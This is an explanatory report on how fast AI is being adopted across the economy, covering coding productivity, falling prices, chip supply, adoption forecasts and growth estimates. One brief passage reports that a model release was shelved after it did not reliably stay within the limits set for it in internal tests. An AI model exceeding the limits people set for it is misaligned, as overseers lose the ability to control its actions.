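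The gain also took time to build. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and had roughly doubled nine months later. Heavier users gained more, though this may be because productive developers use AI more. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Undocumented knowledge about the older code could explain the difference, but so could the more modern technology in the newer repositories.

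Code review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests across the company more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance. The company coped largely by moving review to AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that obvious faults did not become more common, but this measure may not capture problems that develop slowly.

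He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, since few companies offer such favourable conditions. They also measured changes to code rather than products that customers buy. MIT Sloan reported in September that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

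The formula can reconcile the first two of those figures. If the accelerated work goes 2.8 times faster and releases come out 1.3 times as often, that work must make up about 36% of the work needed for a release. Even instantaneous coding would then yield only about 1.6 times as many releases. This estimate is rough because 180% is the largest rise found, it may not come from the same developers as the 30%, and teams might also put more into each release. But the gap between the two figures is wide enough that counts of code written are a poor guide to how much more software firms produce.

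### Falling prices and rising bills

Price is the fastest-shrinking obstacle to adoption. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought*, a September 2026 study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. For each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date. Their costs include both the number of tokens the model used (the chunks of text by which developers charge) and the price per token.

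The price of AI has fallen faster than that of any other technology in a study covered by the Portuguese technology outlet Pplware in *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. In the first half of 2025, one of OpenAI's models correctly answered 81% of the doctoral-level science questions in one test, at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question. DNA sequencing, which had the next fastest price decline, became 1.84 times cheaper a year between 2001 and 2025.

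The cost of reaching a new score falls by about 66% a quarter at first but 32% a quarter two years later, or roughly 75-fold and fivefold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Emberson and Roodman also warn that developers may train models for the tests, that a good score is not the same as useful work, and that real customers don't switch to the cheapest model every week. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates based on other measures that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

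Yet a firm's AI bill can rise even as prices fall, because agents use far more tokens than chatbots do. An agent re-reads the history of the job at every step. Quartz (2026) cites a Stanford study in which agents used 1,000 times as many tokens on coding tasks as ordinary code reasoning and chat. At the company with the doubling target, monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. Even $856 a month is a small part of what a software engineer costs, but a firm with low-paid staff might find it too expensive.

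Cost limits don't seem to be slowing the growth in what AI can do affordably. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looked at the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. That length doubled about every three months, even when the analysis counted only successes that cost less than a set fraction of a person's pay. One weakness is that AI may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length.

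Falling prices could even delay some adoption. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* raises the question of why anyone would adopt a service now if a better and cheaper one is always a few months away. A firm has little reason to put off a chatbot subscription, since it can cancel, but more reason to wait before rebuilding its accounts department around one supplier's agent.

### Computing supply, and work for the agents

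Developers need chips to run these agents, and parts of the supply chain face shortages. The most severe shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and holds what the model is working on. The memory maker Micron expects shortages to worsen in 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Goldman Sachs estimates that a new chip factory can take about three years to build.

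Even so, capacity is growing quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that computing capacity rose 2.6-fold over the year, while the capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, project how many agents the new chips could run. They take expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, calculate how many advanced chips that memory could equip, and multiply by the number of agents each chip could serve.

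Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate of between 33 million and 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models, with an upper bound of nearly 2 billion on cheap models. An agent can run 168 hours a week, so even 33 million of them could log as many hours as about 139 million people working 40-hour weeks. Delays in building data centres could mean these numbers are reached later.

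Li and Bye also ask in their title whether there is work for so many agents. There is already some. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans that Epoch AI published with the polling firm Ipsos in August 2026, one in five said AI now did work they used to give to a colleague or contractor. Epoch AI also reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. But it found that no model met its employee standard, which suggests that many agents would need people to supervise them.

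If every 20 hours of an agent's work needed one hour of human checking, running 33 million agents around the clock would occupy about 7 million full-time checkers, and running 171 million would occupy about 36 million. Finding 7 million checkers is conceivable within a few years, but running 171 million agents would probably require AI to do most of the checking, as it came to do at the software company. More chips make the work that AI accelerates cheaper and faster, but they don't directly affect the rest.

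Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage of computing power would raise the price of the most capable models, while everyday users moved to smaller ones. Because small models soon match the abilities of earlier leading models, a typical firm might face only a modest delay. Firms with jobs that only the newest models can handle would wait longer or pay more.

### Releases that developers delay or restrict

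In 2026 developers themselves began to hold back some models. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's full hacking-related capabilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits people had set for it in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

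So far these decisions have delayed ordinary firms only a little. Epoch AI, an outside group, had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, though this does not prove that every customer could use it. Most firms are also far from using everything the released models can do. Longer delays would matter more if adoption depends on a much more capable system, as the fast case below assumes.

### The slow case

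The classic precedent for slow adoption is factory electrification, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first American central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power around 1900. Their share had reached only slightly more than half by the early 1920s, about forty years after the first stations opened.

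Electric motors worked long before factories gained much from them. Owners had built their factories around a steam engine that turned long overhead shafts, and many at first just replaced the engine with one large motor. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor and arranging the floor to suit the flow of work. That often meant a new building, and few owners would scrap a factory that still made money.

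Computers spread through workplaces faster. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981. About a quarter of American workers used a computer of some kind at work in 1984, and about half did in 1997, according to Census Bureau surveys. It therefore took about 16 years from the launch to reach half of workers, close to Alexander's estimate of 20. Two precedents are too few to show a trend towards faster adoption, and their endpoints are measured differently, in horsepower for one and workers for the other.

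Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that adoption is speeding up. Generative AI reached American adults faster than personal computers, which took three years to reach 20% of them. But they think generative AI's adoption could be slower after adjusting for cost and hours of use, since computers were expensive and a chatbot may be free.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI cannot improve in isolation from its use. Researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, people adopt the products, and organisations and laws adapt. The earlier stages depend on lessons from the later ones. Second Thoughts contrasts AlphaZero, which learned to beat every human at chess in hours by playing against itself, with Waymo's cars, which had to learn on roads over about two decades. If most valuable work is more like driving than chess, every round of improvement must wait for a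 round of deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people will keep supervising AI, partly because badly controlled systems make too many expensive mistakes.

The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion without looking closely at the technology. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* on Overcoming Bias (GPT here means "general purpose technology"), he argues that steam, electricity and computers all took decades because firms had to reorganise and build complementary equipment and skills. He sees no reason why AI should differ. He answers the objection that AI spreads over the internet and understands plain language by arguing that adding economic value takes much more than either.

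Hanson's test is whether AI noticeably changes economic growth or the share of people who work. That would come later than routine use in most industries, so he could be right that it will take decades even if integration took ten years. His argument also depends on AI being like earlier technologies, which the other side denies.

### The fast case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI would become a "drop-in remote worker", which a firm could take on much like a new employee. Fitting today's systems into a business takes a lot of tedious work. He thought better systems would need less of this work and might arrive before firms had finished it for the weaker ones. Adoption could then jump instead of climbing steadily.

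Alexander suggests that a company could sign a contract one day and have the AI start connecting itself to the company's systems the next, without first hiring technicians and security experts. The AI could also write a staff training plan. He gives a 25% chance that the diffusion gap will be under three years. He adds that AI companies' revenue has already grown faster than that of personal computer companies at the same stage.

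This argument is strongest where a shortage of skills caused past delays. Firms had to find people who could install computers and teach others to use them, and AI could supply that labour at very low cost. An office like the wholesaler's also needs less physical rebuilding than a factory did, because it has no overhead shafts to remove.

AI can do less to shorten delays that come from a need for permission or agreement. It can draft a new approval process for a wholesaler, but the finance director must still accept it, and the auditor, the bank and the insurer may each have a say. An AI system also can't take the legal blame when it pays the wrong supplier. Competition might push these people to decide faster, as firms that wait lose business to those that adopt sooner, but that takes time too.

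Supporters of the fast case can also point to how readily people give up supervision. Second Thoughts sums up *AI as Normal Technology* as a prediction that no fast path leads to extremely general AI, plus a choice to keep people closely in charge. At He and colleagues' company, the share of code changes that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. The company was unusually keen on AI, and faulty business software does less harm than a faulty drug, but the slow case relies on more restraint than this.

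### What would tell the two cases apart

The case for fast adoption concerns a system that nobody has built yet, so slow adoption of today's AI does not refute it. Waiting for that system would settle the question too late to be much use, so a better approach is to track whether each generation of models takes less human effort to deploy than the last.

Setup time is the most direct measure. For similar firms and jobs, researchers could record how many weeks pass between a firm's contract with an AI supplier and regular use of the system, and how much the firm spends on consultants and engineers for every dollar it spends on AI. As models improve, both figures should fall steeply in the fast case and stay much the same in the slow case.

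A similar comparison could start from He and colleagues' study, in which developers took about nine months to double their output. If people who start with next year's models double theirs in two months, better models have reduced how much users need to learn. Testing this would require several companies that adopt at different times, because He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from that of longer practice when both increased together. If gains in old code caught up with those in new code, that would also suggest that AI had become better at working out what nobody wrote down.

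Small firms rarely have an IT department, so they should benefit most from AI that installs itself. As such AI becomes available, their adoption should start to catch up with that of large firms. The Census figures for the first half of 2026 showed no sign of this.

The two sides also disagree about how much human checking will remain once AI errors become rare. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their work specifying and overseeing what AI does. On the fast view, human checking should shrink soon after AI becomes reliable enough, even where mistakes are expensive. Insurers' terms and auditors' rules may show whether human checking is shrinking before employment figures do, since a firm can hardly let AI close its books alone until its auditor accepts the result.

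## How is the pace of adoption projected?

Researchers project the pace of adoption in three main ways: they fit a curve to counts of adopters, extrapolate the growth of AI companies' revenue, or estimate which tasks AI could do profitably and how much that would add to output. Each method needs at least one number that nobody can measure yet, and much of the disagreement between published projections comes from assuming different values for it.

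### Fitting an S-shaped curve

Technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer potential users remain. The standard formula for this pattern is the logistic curve:

*A*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *A*(*t*) is the share of firms that use the technology at time *t*. *K* is the ceiling, the largest share that will ever use it. The rate *r* sets how steeply the curve climbs, and *m* is the date when adoption reaches half of the ceiling. A forecaster finds the values of *K*, *r* and *m* that best fit the adoption data so far, then uses the curve to project future adoption.

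The ceiling is the hardest part of a logistic curve to estimate. Adoption, *A*, grows at a proportional rate of *r*(1 − *A*/*K*), where *K* is the ceiling. While few firms have adopted, *A*/*K* is close to zero and the growth rate is close to *r*, whatever the ceiling is. The ceiling noticeably affects the data only once growth slows, and by then much of the adoption the forecaster wanted to predict has already happened.

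In response to the Census Bureau's new question, about 18% of American firms reported using AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. The ratio of users to non-users therefore rose 28%, from 18 to 82 to 22 to 78. If every firm will eventually use AI and adoption follows a logistic curve, this ratio will keep growing at the same rate and reach one to one, or half of all firms, around the end of 2029.

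If only 30% of firms will ever find a use for AI, the ratio of users to remaining potential users has risen by 83%, from 18:12 to 22:8. Adoption is then already close to its limit and reaches only 27% by late 2027.

| Assumed ceiling | March 2027 | November 2027 | November 2029 | Half of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26.6% | 32% | 50% | End of 2029 |
| 60% | 26.3% | 31% | 43% | Spring 2031 |
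| 30% | 25.0% | 27% | 29% | Never |

All three curves pass exactly through both Census readings. They only illustrate the problem, because two readings cannot determine three unknowns. A third reading in March 2027 would not be enough to distinguish the curves with ceilings of 60% and 100%. Those curves would differ by 0.3 percentage points that month, and the Census rate moved between 17% and 20% in the six months to May 2026.

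Even with a known ceiling, small errors in the July figure can shift the projection by years. If the ceiling is 100%, half of firms would be using AI in early 2031 if the true July figure was 21%, or in early 2029 if it was 23%.

The ceiling on adoption can also change. A firm with no use for the AI of 2026 may have one for the AI of 2028, and a curve fitted to past adoption can't account for that. Some forecasters avoid the problem by using a curve from older technologies. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a collection of published estimates, reports that the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, assumed in 2025 that 40% to 50% of workers would use the technology by the end of AI's first decade. But 39% of American workers were already using generative AI in a given week by mid-2026. If the decade began with ChatGPT's release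 in late 2022, the curve underestimated how quickly workers would start using AI. It might still be about right for integration, which the number of users does not measure.

### Extending AI companies' revenue

Revenue has an advantage over surveys because customers have to pay. Forecasters usually use the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a revenue run rate of $81 billion in a filing for its stock market listing, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 11 November 2026). OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, according to unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose article appears in the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That figure had barely changed in two months and was nearly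 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said publicly that the company ended September with close to $50 billion, but *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on anonymous sources, put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion late that month. Friar's figure is the better one to use because it is on the record, unless Mills's sources were counting something else.

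A growing company's run rate can be far above its revenue over the past year. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter. Four such quarters would total $68 billion, but the company's figures imply revenue of only about $35 billion over the twelve months to September. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or $40 billion annualized. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also notes that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so any sum of the two is approximate.

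With that caution, the two run rates add up to $131 billion. American employers pay roughly $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so the total is about 1% of that. The total overstates American spending, because both companies sell worldwide. It may understate the work done, because AI is often much cheaper than the labour it replaces. If a wholesaler pays $5 for AI to do $100 of clerical work, only a twentieth of the work's value appears in the revenue figure.

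The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses revenue to help estimate when AI will be able to do most work. AI that can do a large share of paid work should earn revenue that is large relative to total wages. A forecaster can therefore choose a revenue level on that scale and extrapolate revenue growth to estimate when AI will reach it. Forecasters can then use this estimate to check forecasts from other methods, such as those based on the length of tasks AI can complete.

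Suppose the chosen level is a tenth of current US wages, or $1.3 trillion. The date then depends almost entirely on the growth rate:

| Growth in combined run rate | Reaches $1.3 trillion |
|---|---|
| 4.7-fold a year (Anthropic's third-quarter pace) | Spring 2028 |
| 3-fold a year | End of 2028 |
| 2-fold a year | Early 2030 |
| 1.5-fold a year | Summer 2032 |

Recent growth does little to narrow this range, because the ceiling on revenue is also unknown. Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 140% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. If it kept growing at the second-quarter pace, it would exceed all American wages by the spring of 2028, which nobody expects. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter and then stalled. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's growth may stay exponential over the coming year,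 or that demand for its coding agent and other products may be close to saturation.

### What distorts revenue as a sign of integration

Revenue can understate growth in AI use because prices are falling fast. If the average price halved, use could double without raising revenue. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) describes GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI priced 50% below two of its other models and aimed at jobs such as invoice processing. A wholesaler that moved its invoices from one of those models to Terra would cut its payments to OpenAI by about half, while AI did the same share of its work. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn could therefore coincide with growing use, although the Journal's sources mainly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2.

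Subsidies distort the figures in both directions. Only about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, so subscription revenue misses most of the people who use it. But OpenAI also made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. Much of that presumably went on developing new models, but if prices had to cover all its costs, some current customers would probably use AI less. Anthropic is much nearer to covering its operating costs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company returned to an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion.

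Some AI revenue comes from other AI companies. A start-up that sells an accounting agent may pay Anthropic with its investors' money long before any accounts department depends on the product. Five customers provided about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Muppidi and Hirsch, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*, 2026). Anthropic did not name them, so outsiders can't tell how much of that revenue reflects final use. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $110 billion on cloud services from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). Anthropic's payments to Amazon do not inflate its own revenue, but they would mislead a forecaster who measured adoption by cloud companies' AI revenue instead.

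Coding also makes revenue a less reliable measure of adoption across the economy. Anthropic focused early on training its models for coding, which brought it many of its business customers. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, and coding agents use many tokens. If software firms doubled their spending on AI while spending in every other industry stayed flat, total revenue would rise quickly, but AI would be no closer to routine use in most industries. Advertising will increasingly distort the figures too. It already brings OpenAI $3 billion a year at the current rate, and none of that is payment for work that AI does.

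Trials can make a run rate look more permanent than it is. If a wholesaler spends $5,000 in October to have an agent sort ten years of old invoices, a run rate based on that month would count $60,000 a year, though the firm may spend nothing more. Muppidi and Hirsch note that many of Anthropic's customers could reduce or cancel their spending at any time.

So far, increased spending by customers who stay has more than made up for the revenue lost from those who leave. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that a group of existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as it had a year before. Over the same year, the number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 in twelve months rose from about 950 to more than 11,900, which is good evidence that heavy use has spread to more organisations. However, a few very large accounts could explain most of the 900%, and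 neither figure distinguishes software firms from hospitals or wholesalers. Revenue from customers outside technology who have paid for at least a year would be better than total revenue for projecting integration, if the companies published it.

### Building up from tasks

The task-based method starts with the tasks that make up people's work. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used it to estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. His inputs are now out of date, but later researchers still use his method.

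Acemoglu relied on a result called Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 1% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, the theorem implies that total productivity rises by about 0.1%. The calculation then goes as follows, with the inputs that Cunningham lists:

1. AI could affect 20% of tasks.
2. Firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, so AI affects 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of all tasks.
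3. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each affected task, so the saving is 0.046 × 0.27 = 1.24%.
4. Labour is only part of what a task costs, because firms also pay for equipment and buildings. Acemoglu's published result implies that labour is about 57% of the cost, which reduces 1.24% to 0.71%.

A gain of 0.71% over ten years is about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this could be too high, because the early evidence on savings came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks, he lowered his estimate of the ten-year gain to less than 0.53%.

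AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) explains the distinction between easy and hard tasks. Easy tasks, such as computing a tax return, have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. With hard tasks, such as diagnosing a cough or hiring the right person, it may be unclear even afterwards whether the work was done well, so AI has less to learn from. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, instead treats difficulty as a continuous scale and expects AI to keep progressing to harder tasks.

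The profitable share is probably the weakest input. The 23% comes from a 2024 study of computer vision, not of language models, and what is profitable depends on prices that have since collapsed. But changing the inputs only goes so far:

| | Acemoglu | Much wider use | Every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Share of those profitable to automate | 23% | 80% | 100% |
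| Saving on labour cost | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain after ten years | 0.7% | 7.4% | 15.4% |
| Points of growth a year | 0.07 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Even if firms used AI for every task in the economy, a 27% saving on labour would add only about 1.4 points a year for a decade. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the formula using their own reading of the evidence and found a median of 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points from records of how people use Claude. The upper figure exceeds the 1.4 points that the table gives for using AI in every task, so wider use alone cannot explain it. Anthropic sells Claude, and the time saved on tasks that people choose to bring to it may differ from the time saved on other tasks.

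The data since 2024 don't clearly favour either side. American workers estimated in mid-2026 that generative AI was saving them 2.2% of their working hours, more than the 1.24% labour saving that Acemoglu allowed for after ten years. But the executives in the four-country survey put AI's effect on productivity over the previous three years at 0.29%, or about 0.1 points a year, which is close to his estimate. The workers and the executives could both be right if firms have turned little of the saved time into extra output.

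### Letting automation pay for more automation

Acemoglu's formula fixes the amount of automation in advance. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduced a model in which the amount of automation depends on investment, which in turn depends on earlier automation. GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, where "endogenous" means that the model calculates automation and investment instead of taking them as given.

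The model centres on what Epoch AI calls the automation feedback loop. Investment buys computing power for training and running AI. More computing power yields more capable AI, which can do more of the economy's tasks. Output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power. Better algorithms strengthen the loop, since the model assumes that the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given level halves every 9 to 16 months.

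With the default settings, the world economy is growing by 30% a year by 2035. Growth can be very fast long before AI does everything. If AI takes over 30% of tasks at almost no cost and the workers who did them move to the other 70%, the bottleneck formula implies that the economy can produce 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as much. That adds 3.6% a year to growth if it takes ten years, or about 20% a year if it takes two. Investment in new machines would add more.

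Epoch AI's results depend heavily on the settings. Cunningham quotes one result in which growth may exceed 20% when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and another in which growth is 12% when 40% of tasks are automated.

The level of investment is the most doubtful part of the projection. In the model, a single planner chooses investment to make households as well off as possible over their lifetimes. The best amount to invest in AI in 2025 by that standard was about $25 trillion, or around a fifth of world output. Actual investors have been far more cautious. Epoch AI puts American spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. Investors do not know whether the model is right, and they cannot count on keeping the gains if it is.

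The loop from computing power to automated tasks also leaves out much of what slows firms down. GATE is therefore more useful for asking how much investment fast automation would justify than for predicting when it will arrive in most industries. Its developers say they designed it for qualitative insights, not precise predictions. Ege Erdil, its lead author, has said he does not personally expect 30% average growth in the United States over the next ten years. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* argues for moderate confidence and against treating explosive growth as impossible or nearly certain.

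### Why growth estimates run from 0.1 to 30 points a year

Cunningham's collection also includes estimates by the OECD, Goldman Sachs, and Korinek with two sets of co-authors. The table shows how much the estimates differ.

| Estimate | Points of growth a year | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 | AI affects 4.6% of tasks in ten years |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | 0.15 | AI eventually automates 23% of exposed tasks; savings grow from 25% to 40% |
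| OECD (2024) | 0.25–0.6 | 30% savings; gains pass between industries |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.68–1.3 | Higher task inputs, or a repeat of past technology booms |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 1.5 | AI replaces up to a quarter of current work |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) | 2.8 | Office and other mental work becomes 30% more productive; innovation speeds up |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | 18 | AI can do all tasks within 20 years |
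| GATE (2025) | 30 | Automation pays for further automation |

Some rows measure total factor productivity, while others measure output per worker or GDP. The last two include growth that would have happened without AI, so they slightly overstate what AI adds.

Forecasts of up to about 1.5 points differ mostly in how many tasks they assume AI affects and how much it saves on each. The mix of industries also matters. If accounting gets cheaper while hospitals and schools stay as they are, people will spend a growing share of their money on hospitals and schools, and average productivity growth will slow. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and the OECD lowers its estimate to account for it.

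Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek get from 1.5 points to 2.8 by adding an effect on innovation. They assume that mental work makes up 60% of the economy, so a 30% gain there raises output by 18%, or about 1.8 points a year for ten years. They add another point a year because the same workers also produce new ideas. Whether AI adds that extra point depends on what kind of invention it is. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everybody had one, and with the dynamo and the microscope, which had longer-lasting effects. The microscope is the closest parallel for faster innovation, because it made research more productive.

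The jump to 18 or 30 points needs a different kind of assumption, that AI can eventually do everything people do. The supply of people limits output while some tasks still need them, but once no task does, output can grow as fast as the economy can build machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages also fall by about 85% at that point because workers compete directly with machines.

Many of the low estimates are compatible with explosive growth from AI able to do all human tasks, because they leave such AI out. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that it would bring explosive growth, but excludes it from most of the analysis and considers only narrower systems. Somebody who thinks such AI is twenty years away could accept both Acemoglu's figure for this decade and Korinek and Suh's for a later one.

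Forecasts of fast growth that rely on technology trends alone have a poor record. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) checks a 2001 prediction by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which implied that the American economy would grow by more than 3.5% a year from about 2002. Growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Computers kept improving as Kurzweil expected, but faster growth did not follow. The same could happen with AI, though Kurzweil's forecast did not depend on computers being able to do most jobs by then.

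Most of these estimates are less informative about the pace of adoption than they look, because the pace is an assumption. Korinek and Suh assumed that full automation would take 20 years in one scenario and five in another. Goldman Sachs's ten-year period starts only once adoption is widespread, so its 1.5 points could arrive in the 2030s or the 2050s. In a working paper described by ProMarket, Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron make the related complaint that economists' models concentrate on what AI can do now and neglect how fast it spreads and how much of each job it can eventually do.

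## What do forecasters expect by 2030?

The median expert in a large survey expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by the end of 2030, nearly three times the share in mid-2026. Economists expect economic growth that year to be only slightly faster than usual. The heads of AI companies expect much more. Scott Alexander's estimates imply a roughly one-in-twelve chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs by then. So far, forecasters have badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but the experts' forecast of how much people would use it at work looks about right.

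### The expert panel on working hours

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people about once a month for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, which ended before November 2025. The 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. Members of the public answer the same questions, as do "superforecasters", who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments.

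The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist 4% of American work hours at the end of 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. The median member of the public predicted 10% for 2030. The institute will judge these forecasts against future editions of Bick, Blandin and Deming's worker survey. If those don't appear, it will use a similar study or, if none exists, the panel's own estimate.

The experts disagreed widely about 2030. A quarter of them put their central estimate at 9% or lower, and another quarter at 30% or higher. Most were also unsure of their own answers. The typical expert gave a 25% chance of a share below 9% and a 25% chance of one above 28%. When Murphy and colleagues combined all the experts' probabilities into one distribution, its middle half ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. Individual uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variation, and disagreement between experts for the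 other 47%.

The starting point is also unclear. Murphy and colleagues compare the 18% with a baseline of 4.1% for November 2024, which implies a more than fourfold rise. But the experts saw a baseline of 2% for September 2024, which implies a ninefold rise. The 2% came from an early version of the survey paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and 4.1% is its midpoint. The question's background text gave a different range, 1.3% to 5.4%, which doesn't match the 2% either.

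The baseline matters because many people forecast by estimating how much something will grow. An expert who expected use to quadruple by the end of 2027 would have answered 8% starting from a baseline of 2%, but about 16% starting from 4.1%. We can't tell how many experts reasoned this way and how many thought 8% sounded plausible.

The prediction site Manifold, where people bet play money, has a small market on the 2027 figure. A copy of it, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, shows a 52% chance that the share will be below 10%, so the market's median is close to the experts' median. Traders also gave a 14% chance that the share will be below 5%, which would now require it to fall.

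### The panel's later forecasts

The panel's eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that since the previous summer, experts had slightly raised their expectations of AI's impact on society by 2040, and superforecasters had raised theirs by more.

The institute also asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

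People often quote the 2050 date without its condition, which has an 80% chance of being met. The overall chance of AGI therefore reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). Interpolating halfway between the 50% and 75% dates puts that at about 2057. By the same arithmetic, the overall chance of AGI by 2039 is 20%.

AI could be adopted fairly quickly even if this late date is right, so the date is a poor forecast of when AI will become routine in most industries. A system that outperformed strong professionals in 95% of office occupations would not meet the definition, but firms could use it for most of their office work.

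### Three scenarios for 2030

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to separate what people expect AI to be able to do from how they expect it to affect the economy. Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each respondent gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030, then made forecasts for each one and overall.

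| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student; complete half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 39% |
| Moderate | Complete almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47% |
| Rapid | Surpass people at most mental and physical tasks; finish years of research in months or days; work in any home or factory through robots | 14% |

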